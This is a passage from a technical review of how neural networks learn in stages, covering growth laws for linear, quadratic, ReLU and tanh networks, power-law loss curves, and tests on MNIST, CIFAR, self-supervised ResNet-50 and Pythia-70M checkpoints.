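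For online training, they kept the units' weight vectors perpendicular and of length one, and fitted their sizes afterwards. This takes about d examples when α is above 1/2 and about d r^(1+α) when it is below, though they suspect that d r would be enough in the second case. A lazy network needs about d² examples to learn a quadratic target. They also ran online training without the constraint, on 3,200 inputs and 2,400 target directions with α = 1, and again saw a power-law loss curve.

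All these results assume fresh examples at every step. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) instead describes gradient flow on a fixed training set, in the limit where the numbers of hidden units, inputs and examples all become large.

### Power laws at higher information exponents

In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of sum for functions with information exponent above 2. In their network, each unit's outgoing weight is the squared length of its weight vector, so size and direction train together. The number of target directions can grow only as a small power of d.

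Take the fourth Hermite polynomial, with information exponent 4. If the target direction has coefficient c, the squared overlap of a unit with it follows

d(m²)/dt = 8c (m²)²

This is again the quadratic law, now for m². The unit aligns with the direction at about time 1/(8c m(0)²), so the order of learning depends on both the initial overlaps and the coefficients. With 10,000 inputs, suppose one unit starts with overlap 0.02 with a direction of coefficient 1, and another starts with overlap 0.03 with a direction of coefficient 0.5. The second unit aligns first, at time 278 against 313. Under the linear law of the quadratic network, the stronger direction would emerge well before the weaker one, because the time depends only logarithmically on the starting overlap.

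Ren and colleagues predicted the full order with a greedy rule. The rule selects the unit and direction with the largest product of the direction's coefficient and their squared initial overlap, removes both, and repeats. For exponents above 4, the product uses a higher power of the overlap. They proved that each direction emerges in a narrow window around its predicted time and that the surplus units stay close to zero, so the units separate, as they do when both layers of a quadratic network learn. The number of units needed exceeds the number of directions to be learned by only a logarithmic factor, whereas an earlier proof required a width that grew exponentially as the weakest coefficient shrank. The number of examples needed grows as d^(k−1) times a power of the number of directions.

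If the coefficients fall as j^(−α) with α above 1/2, the loss at a fixed learning rate follows the same power t^(−(2α−1)/α) as in the quadratic case. Random initial overlaps don't change the exponent, because with enough units, every direction has a unit that starts reasonably well aligned with it. The information exponent stretches the time axis by a power of d, but the slope of the curve depends only on α, so the slope doesn't show how hard the individual pieces were to learn.

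If the learning rate has to suit the number of training examples n, the loss curve is shallower in n than in training time t. Weaker directions require smaller steps, so the loss falls as n^(−(2α−1)/(2α)). For α = 1, that is 1/√n instead of 1/t.

Ren and colleagues checked the theory on 2,048 inputs and 1,024 target directions with α = 0.8. If the computing budget is width times steps, and the best width is used for each budget, the predicted loss falls as the budget to the power −1/3. The trained networks gave a slightly steeper slope, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the networks' finite width.

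Both theorems assume a power law in the target and derive one in the loss. They don't explain why the pieces of a real task should have power-law strengths. They also assume that the inputs vary equally in every direction, which is not true of natural data.

### Unequal inputs: a fast start and a slow finish

In *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) put the power law in the inputs instead of the target. They studied phase retrieval, which means recovering a signal from intensity measurements alone. This amounts to training a single quadratic unit with a fixed outgoing weight. The variance of input coordinate i is proportional to i^(−γ), with γ > 1, and the variances sum to 1. The entries of the true weight vector w* are all similar in size.

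Training has three phases. In the first, the overlap with w*, weighted by input variance, grows exponentially from about 1/√d and escapes after a time of order ln d. A larger γ speeds up the escape. In the second, the weighted overlap and the size of the output approach their final values. The loss depends only on these two numbers, so it is close to zero by the end of this phase. Most of the individual weights are still wrong, but errors on coordinates that hardly vary add little to the loss.

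In the third phase, each weight approaches its correct value separately:

dw_i/dt ≈ 8 λ_i (w*_i − w_i)

This is the equation of a one-layer network, in which the input variance λ_i sets the speed. With γ = 2 and many inputs, the error halves in a time of 0.14 for the first coordinate, 14 for the tenth, and about 140,000 for the thousandth. The number of coordinates learned grows as t^(1/γ), so for γ = 2, learning twice as many takes four times as long. The average squared error of the weights stays near its starting value through the first two phases, then begins to fall.

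Worschech and Rosenow found a similar trade-off in their teacher-student networks. In Watanabe and colleagues' linear networks, Σ_xx also determines the speed of learning late in training. Braun and colleagues proved their results for gradient flow. An experiment with online training showed the same slowdown for steeper input spectra, but there is still no proof for finite steps.

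## ReLU, tanh and deep nonlinear networks, 2018 to 2026

The linear and quadratic growth laws describe networks whose output is a polynomial in the weights, but most networks in use have hidden units with a non-polynomial activation function such as ReLU or tanh. Zhang and colleagues extend the two laws to these networks. While a unit's weights are small, its weighted sum z is also small, and only the lowest power of z in the activation's expansion around zero matters. If that power is one, the weights grow under the linear law and directions separate, and if it is two or more, units separate.

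The rule assumes that the data contain a signal for the lowest-order term. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a Taylor series around zero that begins with z/2 + 0.4z², so directions should normally separate. But if the inputs are Gaussian and the correct output is x_1², then Σ_yx is zero and the linear term gets no signal. The quadratic term then drives learning, and the rule predicts that units separate.

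Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on two-layer networks trained to match a teacher network with two hidden units and the same activation. Each input was a pair of independent Gaussian numbers.

| Activation | Expansion near zero | Weights after the first drop in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| tanh z | z − z³/3 + ... | All units along one line |
| sin z | z − z³/6 + ... | All units along one line |
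| z tanh z | z² − z⁴/3 + ... | One large unit, the others near zero |
| z³ | z³ | One large unit, the others near zero |

The networks with z tanh z and z³ then stayed on a plateau until another unit grew, and ended with two large units. Sigmoid units, which output 1/(1 + exp(−z)), follow neither law because they output ½ at z = 0. Their outgoing weights grow at a constant rate from the start whenever the average correct output isn't zero.

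### Why tanh networks need not continue in stages

In the tanh run, the correct output was tanh(x_1) + tanh(2x_2). Because there was only one output, Σ_yx had only one input pattern, and the weights first grew along it. This pattern lay about 50 degrees from the x_1 axis, so it was a mixture of the teacher's two directions, x_1 and x_2.

A linear network would stay close to this line until it reached the next saddle, because gradient flow preserves linear relations between linear units. Tanh units break the relation once their summed inputs are no longer small. For example, two units with incoming weights 1 and 2 along the same line, and outgoing weights 1 and 2, together output tanh(z) + 2 tanh(2z), where z is the input's component along that line. This is close to 5z when z is small. A single unit with both weights equal to √5 also outputs about 5z for small z, but at z = 1 the pair gives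 2.69 and the single unit 2.19. The two units in the pair also learn at different relative speeds, because at z = 1 the slope of tanh is 0.42 for the unit with weight 1 and 0.07 for the unit with weight 2.

The network therefore doesn't behave like a one-unit network after the first drop, and it has no particular tendency to reach a one-unit network's best solution. Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks generally don't move from saddle to saddle. Stages can still appear if every unit's summed input stays small enough for tanh to remain almost linear. That may be why the tanh network that Saxe and colleagues trained on tree data in 2013 followed the linear theory reasonably well.

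### Counting weights in a deep layer

For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the rule applies to each layer separately, counting only the weights that belong to a single unit of that layer. In a linear network with three weight matrices, the output multiplies three weights, but each unit of the second hidden layer contributes only one vector of incoming weights, and the first matrix acts as a shared input to all of these units. The conjecture therefore predicts that directions separate, which agrees with earlier work on deep linear networks. In linear attention, the key, query and value weights all belong to the same head, so heads separate.

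In experiments to check this, all six deeper architectures learned in stages. On the plateau, the first-layer weights of linear and ReLU networks, with or without convolutions, lay along one line or ray. A linear transformer and a network with a quadratic hidden layer had one large unit instead.

The number of layers that have to escape can also be smaller than the network's depth. Many deep networks have skip connections, which carry a signal around one or more layers and add it back. Zhang and colleagues compared linear networks that had four weight matrices and skip connections bypassing no layers, one layer or two. Networks learned faster when the connections bypassed more layers. The weights in a bypassed layer can stay near zero while the others grow, so the network behaves like a shallower one.

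### ReLU units turn before they grow

ReLU has a kink at zero, so it has no expansion there. Its growth is still of the linear kind, because doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles its output. For a network with one output, let G(g) be the average over the training examples of the correct output times ReLU(g·x). While the network's own output is negligible, unit i follows

dh_i/dt = G(g_i), dg_i/dt = h_i ∇G(g_i)

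Suppose a unit's outgoing weight has the same magnitude as its incoming weight vector, a balance that gradient flow preserves. The unit's size then grows at a relative rate equal to G at its current direction, or −G if the outgoing weight is negative. Its direction turns at a speed that doesn't depend on its size. The unit turns towards a nearby peak of G if its outgoing weight is positive, and towards a nearby low point if it is negative.

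Turning takes a fixed time, while growth to ordinary size takes a time proportional to ln(1/ε). With small enough initial weights, the units therefore finish turning before the loss changes, as in silent alignment. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly described this in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018). Tsoy and Konstantinov point out in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) that the earlier paper's treatment of weights near zero was informal.

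In a dataset of four examples, for example, the correct output is 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and −1 for (0, 1) and (0, −1). Σ_yx is zero, so a linear network learns nothing. For ReLU units, G(g) is (|g_1| − |g_2|)/4, which is highest in both directions along the x_1 axis and lowest in both directions along the x_2 axis. Suppose a unit has an outgoing weight of 0.001 and incoming weights of length 0.001 that start 40 degrees from (1, 0). The incoming weights line up with the x_1 axis after 2.2 units of time, when the unit's size is still only 0.0014. The unit then grows at a rate of ¼ and takes about 26 more units of time to approach a size of 1.

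Each randomly initialised unit in this example ends up in one of the four directions with equal probability, and the aligned network needs all four to fit the data. The chance that all four are covered is 78% with ten units and 99% with twenty. Tsoy and Konstantinov proved a general version for classification with a slightly smoothed ReLU, in which the number of units needed to cover every direction where |G| is largest grows only as log(1/δ), where δ is the accepted risk of missing one. Units that settle elsewhere grow more slowly and stay negligible while the leading ones reach ordinary size. During that growth, the network behaves like a smaller one with a single unit for each leading direction.

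Tsoy and Konstantinov also studied the end of training on data with a similar crosswise pattern and found that the network came to depend even more on a few simple features. Their image experiments support the view that features from the middle of training can be more useful for new tasks than features from the end.

### When alignment leaves too few directions

Early alignment can also leave a network unable to fit its training data. Suppose a ReLU network with one input and a bias is trained on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, with target outputs 2, 1 and 2. The only peak of G is the direction that uses the bias alone, so every unit with a positive outgoing weight that is active on at least one example turns towards it. Units with negative outgoing weights shrink and turn until they are inactive on all three examples.

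The remaining units are active on every example, so ReLU leaves their inputs unchanged. The network can therefore only compute a straight line, and it settles on the constant 5/3. If the initial weights are small enough, the loss (half the average squared error) falls from 1.5 to 0.11 and stays there however wide the network is, even though three units could fit the data exactly. No small change in the weights lowers the loss, so the network is at a local minimum, whereas a point like this in a linear network would be a saddle.

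Boursier and Flammarion studied this problem in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training Is a Two-Edged Sword* (2025). Zhang and colleagues summarise this and related work as showing that alignment hinders training when the incoming weights gather in a few directions but a perfect fit requires them to point in all directions.

### Choosing between a linear and a nonlinear solution

The two networks in these examples differ in which units are active on which inputs. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses activation patterns to connect ReLU networks to the linear theory. It compares a ReLU network with a gated linear network, in which fixed switches determine the examples on which each group of units is active. Each group learns like a linear network with its own Σ_yx, computed only from those examples, and the singular values of that matrix determine how fast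 it learns.

In their simplest task, the first two input coordinates are 1 or −1, and the class depends on whether they are equal. A third coordinate is Δ for one class and −Δ for the other. A network can separate the classes using the third coordinate alone, with one group of units per class, each with a singular value of Δ/2. It can also use four groups, one per example, each with a singular value of √(2 + Δ²)/4. The singular values, and so the learning speeds, are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82.

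A ReLU network with 128 hidden units closely followed whichever gated network learned faster. When Δ was below 0.82, it therefore learned a nonlinear solution, even though a simpler, linear boundary separates the classes for any Δ above zero.

A gated network can match any ReLU network by copying its pattern of active units, but this explains little unless a few patterns cover all the examples. The method also assumes that the weights align with the singular vectors of each group's data, as in the exact solutions for linear networks.

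### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

If a ReLU network has L weight matrices and no bias terms, multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, used this property to follow the weights as they leave the origin, treating them as one long vector and separating its length from its direction. When the initial weights are small enough, the vector turns to an escape direction, which is a direction it keeps as it grows, before the loss changes noticeably. The growth follows the same laws as in linear networks of the same depth, at a rate that depends on the direction's escape speed.

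In their main theorem, Bantzis and colleagues prove that along the fastest escape direction, the singular values other than the largest contribute at most a share of order 1/√ℓ to the sum of squared singular values in layer ℓ, counted from the input. This share is zero for a rank-one matrix, so deeper layers are closer to rank one. ReLU also changes the signal less in deeper layers, because most of the sums it receives are positive.

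The early layers can have rank higher than one during the first escape. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight inputs at equal distances around a circle, gave them alternating targets of 1 and −1, and considered a network with three weight matrices. The best escape direction with rank one in every layer has speed 0.414. Another direction has speed 0.5, and it uses four units in the first hidden layer and a first matrix of rank two. Networks trained from random weights did escape in the faster direction, and wider ones did so more often. In a linear network, every layer has rank one during the first escape if the largest singular value is unique.

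The theorem describes how rank changes with depth, but its constants are too large to give a useful estimate at practical depths. With the eight-point data and an escape speed of 0.5, the bound on the share outside the largest singular value only drops below 1 after about 115,000 layers. The effect appears in much shallower networks. In a network with six weight matrices trained on MNIST, each matrix had one dominant singular value after the first escape, most clearly in layers four to six. A second dominant singular value emerged towards the end of training.

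Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that deep ReLU networks learn in stages of increasing bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of intermediate values through which a network can pass all the information it needs to compute a given function. They prove nothing about the later stages. Gradient descent may miss the fastest escape direction, and finding it can take exponentially many units in the worst case. Plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four, so ReLU networks may need depth as well as small initial weights to learn in clear stages.

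### How long a smooth deep network waits

Rawal and DeWeese studied the length of the first plateau in deep networks with smooth activations that are zero at zero and have a positive slope there, such as tanh and GELU. The network has one output. The first r weight matrices start at size ε, and the others start at ordinary size. The escape ends when the typical strength of the small layers reaches a fixed threshold. Let Γ be the length of the vector E[yx], the average product of the correct output and the input. The escape time is then of order

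- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2,
- ε^−(r−2)/Γ for r of 3 or more.

These are the escape times of linear networks of depth r. With a single output, Γ is the singular value of Σ_yx. The total number of layers changes only the constants, so a network with ten weight matrices, two of which start small, can escape far sooner than one with four matrices that all start small.

The proof needs a substitute for a conservation law that holds in linear and ReLU networks. In those networks, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers, which keeps the small layers growing together. A smooth activation σ breaks this law by an amount that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z). For tanh this is about −2z³/3, or −0.0007 at z = 0.1, so the law is almost exact near the saddle. Rawal and DeWeese showed that the accumulated errors stay small until the network escapes the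 saddle. During this time the layers of ordinary size barely move, while the small ones grow to many times their initial size.

The theorem requires the network's initial output to correlate positively with the target. By symmetry, independent random weights satisfy this only about half the time.

Simulations matched the predicted dependence on ε for r from one to six, with the unknown constant for each r fitted to one run. Rawal and DeWeese also used MNIST and CIFAR-10 images as inputs and computed Γ directly from the training examples. With the constant fitted to a single MNIST run, the formula predicted escape times on both datasets, including when they trained with stochastic gradient descent.

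### Several teacher units, one escape

Because E[yx] is a vector, contributions from different parts of the target can cancel. Suppose a teacher has two hidden units of equal strength and the inputs are white. If the units' directions are perpendicular, Γ is 1.4 times its value for one unit alone. If they are 170 degrees apart, Γ is 0.17 times that value, so the escape takes nearly six times as long as for one unit. Rawal and DeWeese found this slowdown in simulations. Across 18 combinations of input covariance and teacher directions, Γ predicted the escape time to within 0.8% on average, while predictions from the sum of the units' separate strengths were off by 49%.

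If the two contributions cancel completely, Γ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. The network then has to escape through higher-order terms, on a different timescale.

Rawal and DeWeese prove that the same vector, E[yx], determines what the network learns first: up to small errors, the linear part of its output grows only along E[yx]. With white inputs and a teacher made of three perpendicular tanh units of strengths 3, 2 and 1, the network's correlations with all three units grow together in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 as it leaves the first saddle. A two-layer linear network with these strengths as its singular values would instead learn three separate directions, after waiting times in the ratio 2 : 3 : 6.

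This limits where the picture of learning one direction at a time applies. The number of separate directions near the first saddle depends on the rank of Σ_yx, which is one for any single-output task, however many features the target contains. With Gaussian inputs, fitting the joint direction could remove up to 93% of the loss for this teacher. The remaining 7% comes from the curved part of tanh, and the network has to distinguish the teacher's units to learn it. Rawal and DeWeese don't analyse this later phase but expect that it may bring further delays. With several outputs, Σ_yx can have several singular values, so separate escapes become possible again, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

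### Constant, linear and quadratic parts of one function

Even a target with only one hidden direction can take several stages to learn. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023) studied targets that are an unknown function of one weighted sum of Gaussian inputs, where the weights give the hidden direction. If the function were known, a network with a single hidden unit could find the direction, but here a wide two-layer network has to learn both. To make the stages visible, they trained the incoming weights at δ times the speed of the outgoing ones, with δ < 1.

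The target function is a sum of Hermite polynomials, starting with constant, linear and quadratic parts, whose coefficients are B_0, B_1 and B_2. The activation's corresponding coefficients are A_0, A_1 and A_2. The network learns the parts in order, at times that depend on different powers of δ. The table uses A_0 = 0.4, A_1 = 0.5, A_2 = 0.2 and B_0 = 1, B_1 = 2, B_2 = 1, from a simulation in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Gerbelot and Mourrat, 2026).

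| Part of the target | Time to learn it | δ = 10⁻⁴ | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | about δ ln(1/δ)/A_0² | 0.006 | 0.00009 |
| Linear | about √δ ln(1/δ)/(4A_1B_1) | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Quadratic | at least of order δ^(1/4) | 0.1 | 0.03 |

For the quadratic part, the last two columns give only δ^(1/4), without its unknown constant.

Each part follows a different growth law. The constant part depends only on the average outgoing weight, so it approaches its target exponentially from the start, as in a one-layer network. For the linear part, write h for a unit's outgoing weight and m for its overlap with the hidden direction, which starts at zero when there are very many inputs. Early on, the linear part contributes

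dh/dt = A_1B_1 m/δ, dm/dt = A_1B_1 h

Both grow exponentially at rate A_1B_1/√δ, which is the linear law. For the quadratic part, dm/dt = 2A_2B_2 h m, so units with larger outgoing weights grow faster even relative to their size. When the linear part is complete, h is of order δ^(−1/4), which gives the timescale δ^(1/4).

Berthier and colleagues obtained these times with a non-rigorous method. In July 2026, Gerbelot and Mourrat proved the times for the constant and linear parts, assuming positive coefficients and infinitely many units and inputs throughout. For the quadratic part, they analysed only the start of learning, in a simplified version of the equations.

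Gerbelot and Mourrat also correct the earlier calculation by Berthier and colleagues, which ignored the constant and linear parts when analyzing the quadratic part, once the network had learned them. They show that the forces holding those parts in place remain as strong as the ones driving the new growth. In their simulations, ignoring these forces made the quadratic part start growing rapidly much too early. A small fraction of the units grew very large, while the rest readjusted to keep the constant and linear parts correct.

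It is unclear how well this describes networks of realistic size, because the existing error bounds cover these timescales only if the numbers of units and inputs grow exponentially with 1/δ.

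## Evidence from networks trained on real data

Most tests of the theory use synthetic data because researchers can then choose the singular values. Tests on real images, such as the MNIST experiment with networks of up to 99 weight matrices, mostly measured how long training takes rather than what a network learns first. Results from real data bear on three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. The claims are that a network learns in stages or in a definite order, that the data spectrum predicts this order and its timing, and that the size of the initial weights changes the order.

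### Pairs of handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell two MNIST digits apart, using four pairs of digits and both linear and ReLU units. Each network had 784 inputs (one per pixel), 1,000 hidden units and two outputs (one per digit). The initial weights had a variance of 10⁻¹², so a typical weight was about one millionth in size.

The loss curves were noisier than on synthetic data but still had clear plateaus and abrupt drops. One singular value of the first-layer weights grew at the first drop and another at the second. The third-largest singular value stayed close to zero, so the weights had a rank of at most about two.

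For the linear networks, Zhang and colleagues also calculated from the data which singular value should govern each plateau. For the first plateau, they used the largest singular value of Σ_yx. For the second, they removed from Σ_yx the output pattern that accounts for most of the best linear fit and took the largest singular value of the remainder. The last column of the table gives rough timings, calculated by putting these singular values into the equation that Tu and colleagues derived for two-layer linear networks and treating the inputs as white.

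| Digits | Singular value, first plateau | Singular value, second plateau | Half-times of the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 4.20 | 3.90 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| 0 and 8 | 5.21 | 5.21 | 2.2 and 2.2 |
| 5 and 7 | 4.13 | 3.26 | 2.8 and 3.5 |
| 3 and 5 | 4.62 | 1.38 | 2.5 and 7.9 |

The plateau between the two drops was longer for pairs that are hard to tell apart, such as 3 and 5, than for easy pairs such as 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues report that the singular values approximately match the lengths of the plateaus. Images are far from white, so the half-times are useful only for comparing one pair with another.

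The repeated 5.21 for 0 and 8 is hard to interpret. Two singular values of Σ_yx can be equal here only if the average images of the two digits do not overlap, and those of 0 and 8 clearly do. Alternatively, the calculation may have removed the weaker output pattern, although early growth favours the stronger one. The second number for this pair is therefore probably not the singular value that governs the second plateau.

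This is good evidence that learning happens in stages. It is moderate evidence that the spectrum predicts their timing, because the prediction has no fitted constants but covers only four pairs and two directions. It doesn't test the effect of the initial scale, which Zhang and colleagues varied only on synthetic data.

### The average answer first

For digits as similar as 3 and 5, the strong direction probably maps what the two average images have in common to the output (½, ½), the average of the correct answers. The weak direction then maps the difference between those images to the choice of digit. A network would therefore learn to output roughly (½, ½) for both digits before it learned to tell them apart.

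Rubruck and colleagues found that the average output of convolutional networks comes close to the average correct output early in training, as it does in linear networks with a bias term. They trained the networks on eight randomly chosen MNIST digit classes with hierarchical labels, starting from standard random weights instead of tiny ones. The same thing happened with CIFAR-10, photographs of faces, labels that had no hierarchy, and other loss functions.

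The convolutional networks went through the early phase even without a bias term, and Rubruck and colleagues suspected that the images caused it. Digits of different classes have a lot in common, so the matrix of similarities between images has one dominant eigenvector, which is nearly constant across images. To test this explanation, they copied the digits of each class into a separate part of a larger image, and the early phase disappeared once images from different classes no longer overlapped.

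This experiment is the closest to a controlled test of how the data spectrum affects learning on real images. Changing the correlations between the inputs while keeping the labels fixed changes what the network learns first. But the experiment concerns only the strongest direction, so it doesn't show the order in which the network learns the others. The early phase also doesn't require weights that multiply each other. One-layer networks with a bias term go through it too, and a bias added directly to the output starts learning immediately, whatever the size of the other weights.

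The study of people used a similar task. Ten volunteers learned which three plants belonged to each of eight planets, with 176 trials a day for three days. Some plants belonged to four planets and others to only one. At first the volunteers chose the widely shared plants too often, so they got worse at rejecting them for planets where they didn't belong before they got better. The networks made the same mistake. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern.

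The volunteers did not have to learn this way, since linear networks without bias terms master the task without an early bias towards common answers. Rubruck and colleagues can't tell whether the cause in people is the similarity of the pictures or something in the learner. They also found that one-layer networks, in which the early bias is briefer, seemed to resemble people more closely than deeper networks did. This fits the claim about the order of learning, but only weakly supports the idea that people learn like networks with several layers.

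### Learning images without labels

In labelled tasks such as these, the number of outputs limits how many directions Σ_yx can have. *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (Simon, Knutins and colleagues, 2023) studies self-supervised training, which can produce many more stages. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The loss is lower when two altered versions of the same image, such as two different crops, have similar embeddings. It is also lower when embeddings vary across the dataset, which prevents the network from giving every image the same embedding.

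They first solved a one-layer linear model. Let C be the matrix of average products between the embedding coordinates of one version and those of the other. The loss is the sum of squared differences between C and the identity matrix, so for an embedding with d numbers it starts near d. Let ν_1, ν_2, ... be the eigenvalues of the corresponding matrix for the inputs, which measures what the two versions have in common. From small initial weights, each eigenvalue u_j of C follows

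du_j/dt = 8 ν_j u_j (1 − u_j)

The sigmoid law applies here too, even though the network has only one layer, because the weights appear twice in C, once for each version of the image. Each direction is half learned at a time of about ln(1/u_j(0))/(8ν_j), and the loss falls by one as the network learns that direction.

The formula matched a simulation on pairs of crops from 500 CIFAR-10 images, with ten-dimensional embeddings and initial weights of 10⁻⁷. For this model, Simon and colleagues established both the order of learning and its link to the spectrum. They derived the result for random initial weights informally, without claiming a full proof.

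They then trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on STL-10, another photograph dataset, using three popular losses: Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. In one set of runs, they multiplied all the initial weights by a factor between 0.087 and 0.133 and lowered the learning rate. The loss fell in distinct steps, and at each step the embedding gained one dimension. The hidden layers that practitioners normally use for later tasks showed steps at the same times.

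With standard initial weights and learning rates, the eigenvalues still fell into two groups, one that had finished growing and one that had barely started, with few in between. As training went on, eigenvalues moved from the lower group to the upper one. Networks trained with Barlow Twins and VICReg may have learned a few directions at a time instead of one. Simon and colleagues were surprised that SimCLR showed clearer steps, visible even in the loss. A fourth method, BYOL, did not show steps when they first tried it.

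The results for ResNet-50 give much weaker support to the claim about the spectrum. Predictions from the neural tangent kernel at the start of training agreed poorly with the measured curves, so Simon and colleagues left them out of the comparison. Predictions from the kernel after training captured a little over half of the space that the embeddings occupy, which is well above chance. But computing that kernel requires a trained network, so it can't be used to forecast the order of learning.

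The comparison between small and standard initial weights supports the claim that smaller weights make the steps cleaner, but it doesn't isolate their effect because the learning rate also differed. For Barlow Twins, a constant in the loss and a normalisation step differed too. Initial weights about a tenth of the usual size were small enough to produce clear steps in this deep network, whereas the two-layer digit classifiers started at one millionth.

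### Turning feature learning up and down

A cleaner test is to change the starting point while keeping the data and architecture fixed. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* by dividing the network's output by a number γ. They also subtracted the initial output, so that every network's output started at zero. Small γ gives lazy training, and large γ gives strong feature learning.

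Dividing the output by a large γ works much like starting from small weights. Suppose the output is a product of L equal weights that start at 1. After the division, each weight has to grow to about γ^(1/L) before the output reaches 1. If we rescale the weights so that they end at 1, they start at

ε = γ^(−1/L)

For a network with four weight matrices, γ = 100,000 therefore corresponds to initial weights of about 0.06.

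Changing γ also changes the largest stable learning rate, which grows as γ^(2/L) for large γ in the same simple model with L weight matrices. With three or more weight matrices, the time to escape the first saddle, measured as learning rate times steps, grows in proportion to γ. At the largest stable learning rate, escape therefore takes on the order of γ^(1 − 2/L) steps. This equals ε^−(L−2), the escape time of deep linear networks. With four weight matrices, each tenfold increase in γ makes the plateau about three times as long. Above some value of γ, a network can't leave the plateau within a given amount of computation.

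Atanasov and colleagues varied γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and searched for a suitable learning rate at each value. They trained fully connected networks on a million computer-generated digits, convolutional and residual networks on an enlarged version of CIFAR, and vision transformers, which process patches of an image with attention. Each step used a fresh batch of examples, or heavily altered copies when the dataset was small, which kept overfitting from affecting the results.

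At very large γ, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, often with further plateaus and drops afterwards. This pattern appeared in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. When Atanasov and colleagues plotted the loss against time divided by γ, the early parts of the curves for different γ coincided. During the first plateau, the similarities between images in the last hidden layer were already coming to match the labels. Earlier work had demonstrated this silent alignment mainly in linear networks and on a small set of realistic tasks.

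These runs are strong evidence that the scale of the initial weights changes how distinct the stages are. They do not show whether the data spectrum predicts the order of learning, because Atanasov and colleagues did not identify what the networks learned at each drop or compare the drops with the singular values of Σ_yx.

Despite the plateaus, networks with large γ were at least as accurate as those with γ = 1 given enough steps, though the gains levelled off. With too little training, the networks with the largest γ looked worse because they had barely left the plateau. Earlier studies that trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset had found that strong feature learning reduces accuracy, and Atanasov and colleagues attribute the difference to their own use of fresh data.

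### Transformers and language models

There is less evidence from transformers trained on text. Zhang and colleagues count *Transformers Learn Through Gradual Rank Increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) among the works that documented saddle-to-saddle dynamics in attention models. They also cite pruning work in which large transformers kept their performance after researchers removed up to half of the deeper layers and briefly retrained the rest. That result would make sense if networks with skip connections bring layers into use only as needed. But pruning is done on a finished model, so it can't show the order in which the layers became useful.

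Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, examined the whole course of training of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. Its developers published copies of the model, called checkpoints, from many points in training. Honarvar subtracted each checkpoint from the next and applied the singular value decomposition to the resulting weight changes. Each mode in this analysis is a pattern in which many weights change together in fixed proportions. Unlike the directions in Σ_yx, these modes come from the recorded weights, not from the data.

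The 51 checkpoints, covering 143,000 training steps, gave 50 modes. Honarvar ranked the modes on one set of texts by how much they changed the model's output, then tested the ranking on another set. The top 20 modes reproduced the changes in the model's raw scores for the next word with an R² of 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match, but the reconstruction's most likely next word never matched the real model's. With 101 checkpoints and 80 of the 100 modes, the two matched for 64% of the texts.

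When Honarvar kept the modes but calculated their effect on the output from the initial weights, the reconstruction failed, with an R² of −0.018. This suggests that the training of Pythia-70M was far from lazy. A reconstruction using only the five modes that changed the output most reached an R² of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the five modes with the most weight movement. The amount of weight movement was therefore a poor guide to what the model had learned.

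Honarvar found a similar result in five small networks trained to reproduce CIFAR-100 photographs, with 1,961 checkpoints saved from each. Fifty modes recovered the change in output on new images with an average R² of 0.91, although they accounted for only 44% of the squared weight movement.

Honarvar's analysis does not establish an order of learning. Honarvar calculated the modes after training, and their number can't exceed the number of gaps between checkpoints. In Pythia-70M, the checkpoints are about 2,900 steps apart on average, so anything the model learns entirely between two of them merges into a single change. Honarvar did not test whether the same modes appear in the same order when training starts from different random weights, make predictions from the data spectrum, or vary the scale of the initial weights.

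### The objection from smooth loss curves

The main objection to applying this theory to practical networks is that they don't usually start from tiny weights, and their loss curves usually look smooth. In the example with the digits 3 and 5, an ordinary initial weight for a network of that shape is about 0.03. With this value, the equation for white inputs gives half-times of 0.24 and 0.35 for the two directions, down from 2.5 and 7.9. The network still learns the strong direction first, but the two learning curves overlap almost completely and the plateaus vanish.

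The usual reply is that a smooth curve can hide many overlapping steps, as it does when sigmoids with power-law strengths add up. But a smooth curve can equally come from learning that has no steps. Take a lazy network whose kernel eigenvalues are 1/j, and suppose that the initial error along eigenvector j is also 1/j. Its loss, measured as the sum of squared errors, is

Σ_j (1/j²) exp(−2t/j)

From t = 1 onwards this is very close to 1/(2t). The earlier sum of sigmoids, with target strengths of 1/j, also falls as 1/t. The two loss curves have the same shape, but the individual directions behave differently. The table compares the individual directions in the two cases at the time when direction 10 is half learned.

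| Direction | Share learned, separate sigmoids | Share learned, fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | more than 99.99% | 75% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 29% |

When learning follows sigmoidal curves, nearly every direction is either fully learned or barely started at any given time, whereas with a fixed kernel many are partly learned at once. Researchers have to measure progress along individual directions to distinguish the two cases.

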